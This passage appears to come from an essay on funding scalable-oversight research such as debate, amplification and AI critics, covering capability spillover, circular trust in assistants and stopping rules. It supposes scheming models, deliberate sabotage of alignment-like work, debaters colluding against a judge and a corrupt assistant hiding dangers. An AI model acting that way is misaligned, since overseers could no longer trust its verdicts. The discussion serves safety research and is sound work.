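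Neither Shah nor Collman settled whether the harm outweighs the benefit, since neither had a measurement of how much safety research changes what companies do. Shah's seat-belt comparison is weak for the reason Collman gave. Collman's argument is also incomplete, because a fall in perceived risk matters only if it changes somebody's decision. But his last condition is useful to funders on either side, because a project that would fail visibly is much better to fund than one whose failure would look like success.

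Roger thought researchers could get some of that visibility. Training removes behaviours that score worse, so a scheming model has to be as convincing as possible on most questions unless it can avoid trying certain behaviours during training. He therefore expected debate to be adequate against schemers slightly more capable than people, as long as no single error is disastrous. Researchers could check this by training models to sabotage work in a field that resembles alignment research and testing whether debate stops them. Collman had said he knew of no research likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically. This experiment would partly address his concern, but only for the models and sabotage methods tested.

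### Faster capabilities and untrustworthy assistants

Better oversight may also speed up AI progress, an effect known as capability spillover. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that developers should train AI for simpler jobs that people feel competent to judge without AI help, rather than try to build an AI that could run a company. On that view, research on supervising harder jobs is mostly capabilities research.

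One commenter replied that the risk comes from a model's capability, whatever job it has. In their view, training bigger models creates most of the danger, and making a model of a given size more useful could plausibly reduce it. This works only if developers respond to better oversight by settling for smaller models, and they may well keep the large model and give it harder jobs. Another commenter thought that companies would prioritize superhuman supervision as soon as it became feasible, so safety researchers should leave it to them and work on supervision that concerns human values specifically.

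*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* questions the excuse that somebody else will do the work if we don't. The excuse holds until a norm is about to change, when one group's refusal can matter a lot. The last column in the example with invented numbers therefore isn't fixed, because a funder's choices may influence what companies do. Sticking to simple jobs doesn't avoid spillover either. A third commenter pointed out that it would probably require models that learn from fewer examples, which is also a capability.

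The main objection is circularity. People would trust a new system because a trusted assistant helped them check it, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first trustworthy assistant.

The objection is strongest against a safety case that relies on these methods. Amplification starts with questions that a person can answer unaided, but each later round relies on the assistants from the round before. Debate assumes that the two models won't cooperate against the judge, even if neither is honest. A developer would need some reason to believe this of very capable models.

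A team that uses a critic to label this month's outputs can mostly avoid circular reasoning, because it can measure the critic's accuracy on planted errors and on questions whose answers it already knows, without having to trust the critic. This doesn't work for questions where nobody can establish the right answer.

The paper also suggests a partial remedy: have people judge a system once without AI help and once with it, and deploy it only if they find it safe both times. A corrupt assistant then can't get a system approved that unaided people would have rejected, provided that they make the unaided judgment first. But it could still hide a danger that people would never have noticed by themselves, and it could get safe systems rejected.

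### When to change course or stop

Before starting, a team should write down its stopping rules, with a date for each, because people who have spent two years on a method can always find another variation that seems promising.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The theorem's assumptions rarely hold on a sample of the intended tasks | Stop seeking a guarantee for those tasks; keep the critic if it helps raters |
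| Debaters keep finding the same kind of judging error after several rounds of correction | Stop seeking a guarantee with that judge; use the debates to find errors |
| A model trained to sabotage its work gets past the protocol, and the usual checks don't show it | Stop relying on the verdicts where a hidden error could do serious harm; publish the failure |
| The gain over the unaided judge falls below the smallest useful amount in two successive generations of models | End the project |
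| A better prompt or a second look achieves the same gain for less | End the project |
| A company adopts the method and publishes enough for others to copy it | End the outside funding |
| Officials or companies cite the work as evidence of safety that it never tested | Correct them publicly, and fund tests of failure before further improvements |

The first row needs a numerical threshold. For prover-estimator debate, for example, a team could have experts judge how many of 200 real questions of the kind it cares about have a stable argument for the right answer. It might decide beforehand to give up on a guarantee for that kind of question if fewer than half do. For fragile arguments, Li and colleagues' proof is already a reason to stop, unless the project has a new assumption about how people judge.

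An inconclusive experiment shouldn't trigger any of these rules, but a team that lacks the resources to collect enough data has a legitimate reason to end the project.

The funder should also repeat the estimate of counterfactual value every year, because that value can fall sharply even when the research is going well. Suppose a company announces plans to build the same kind of critic, and the share of the middle outcome that companies would produce anyway rises from 50% to 90%. In the example, the tool project's value falls from 8.1 points to 2.1, and the theory project's only from 11.6 to 9.6, before any allowance for harm.
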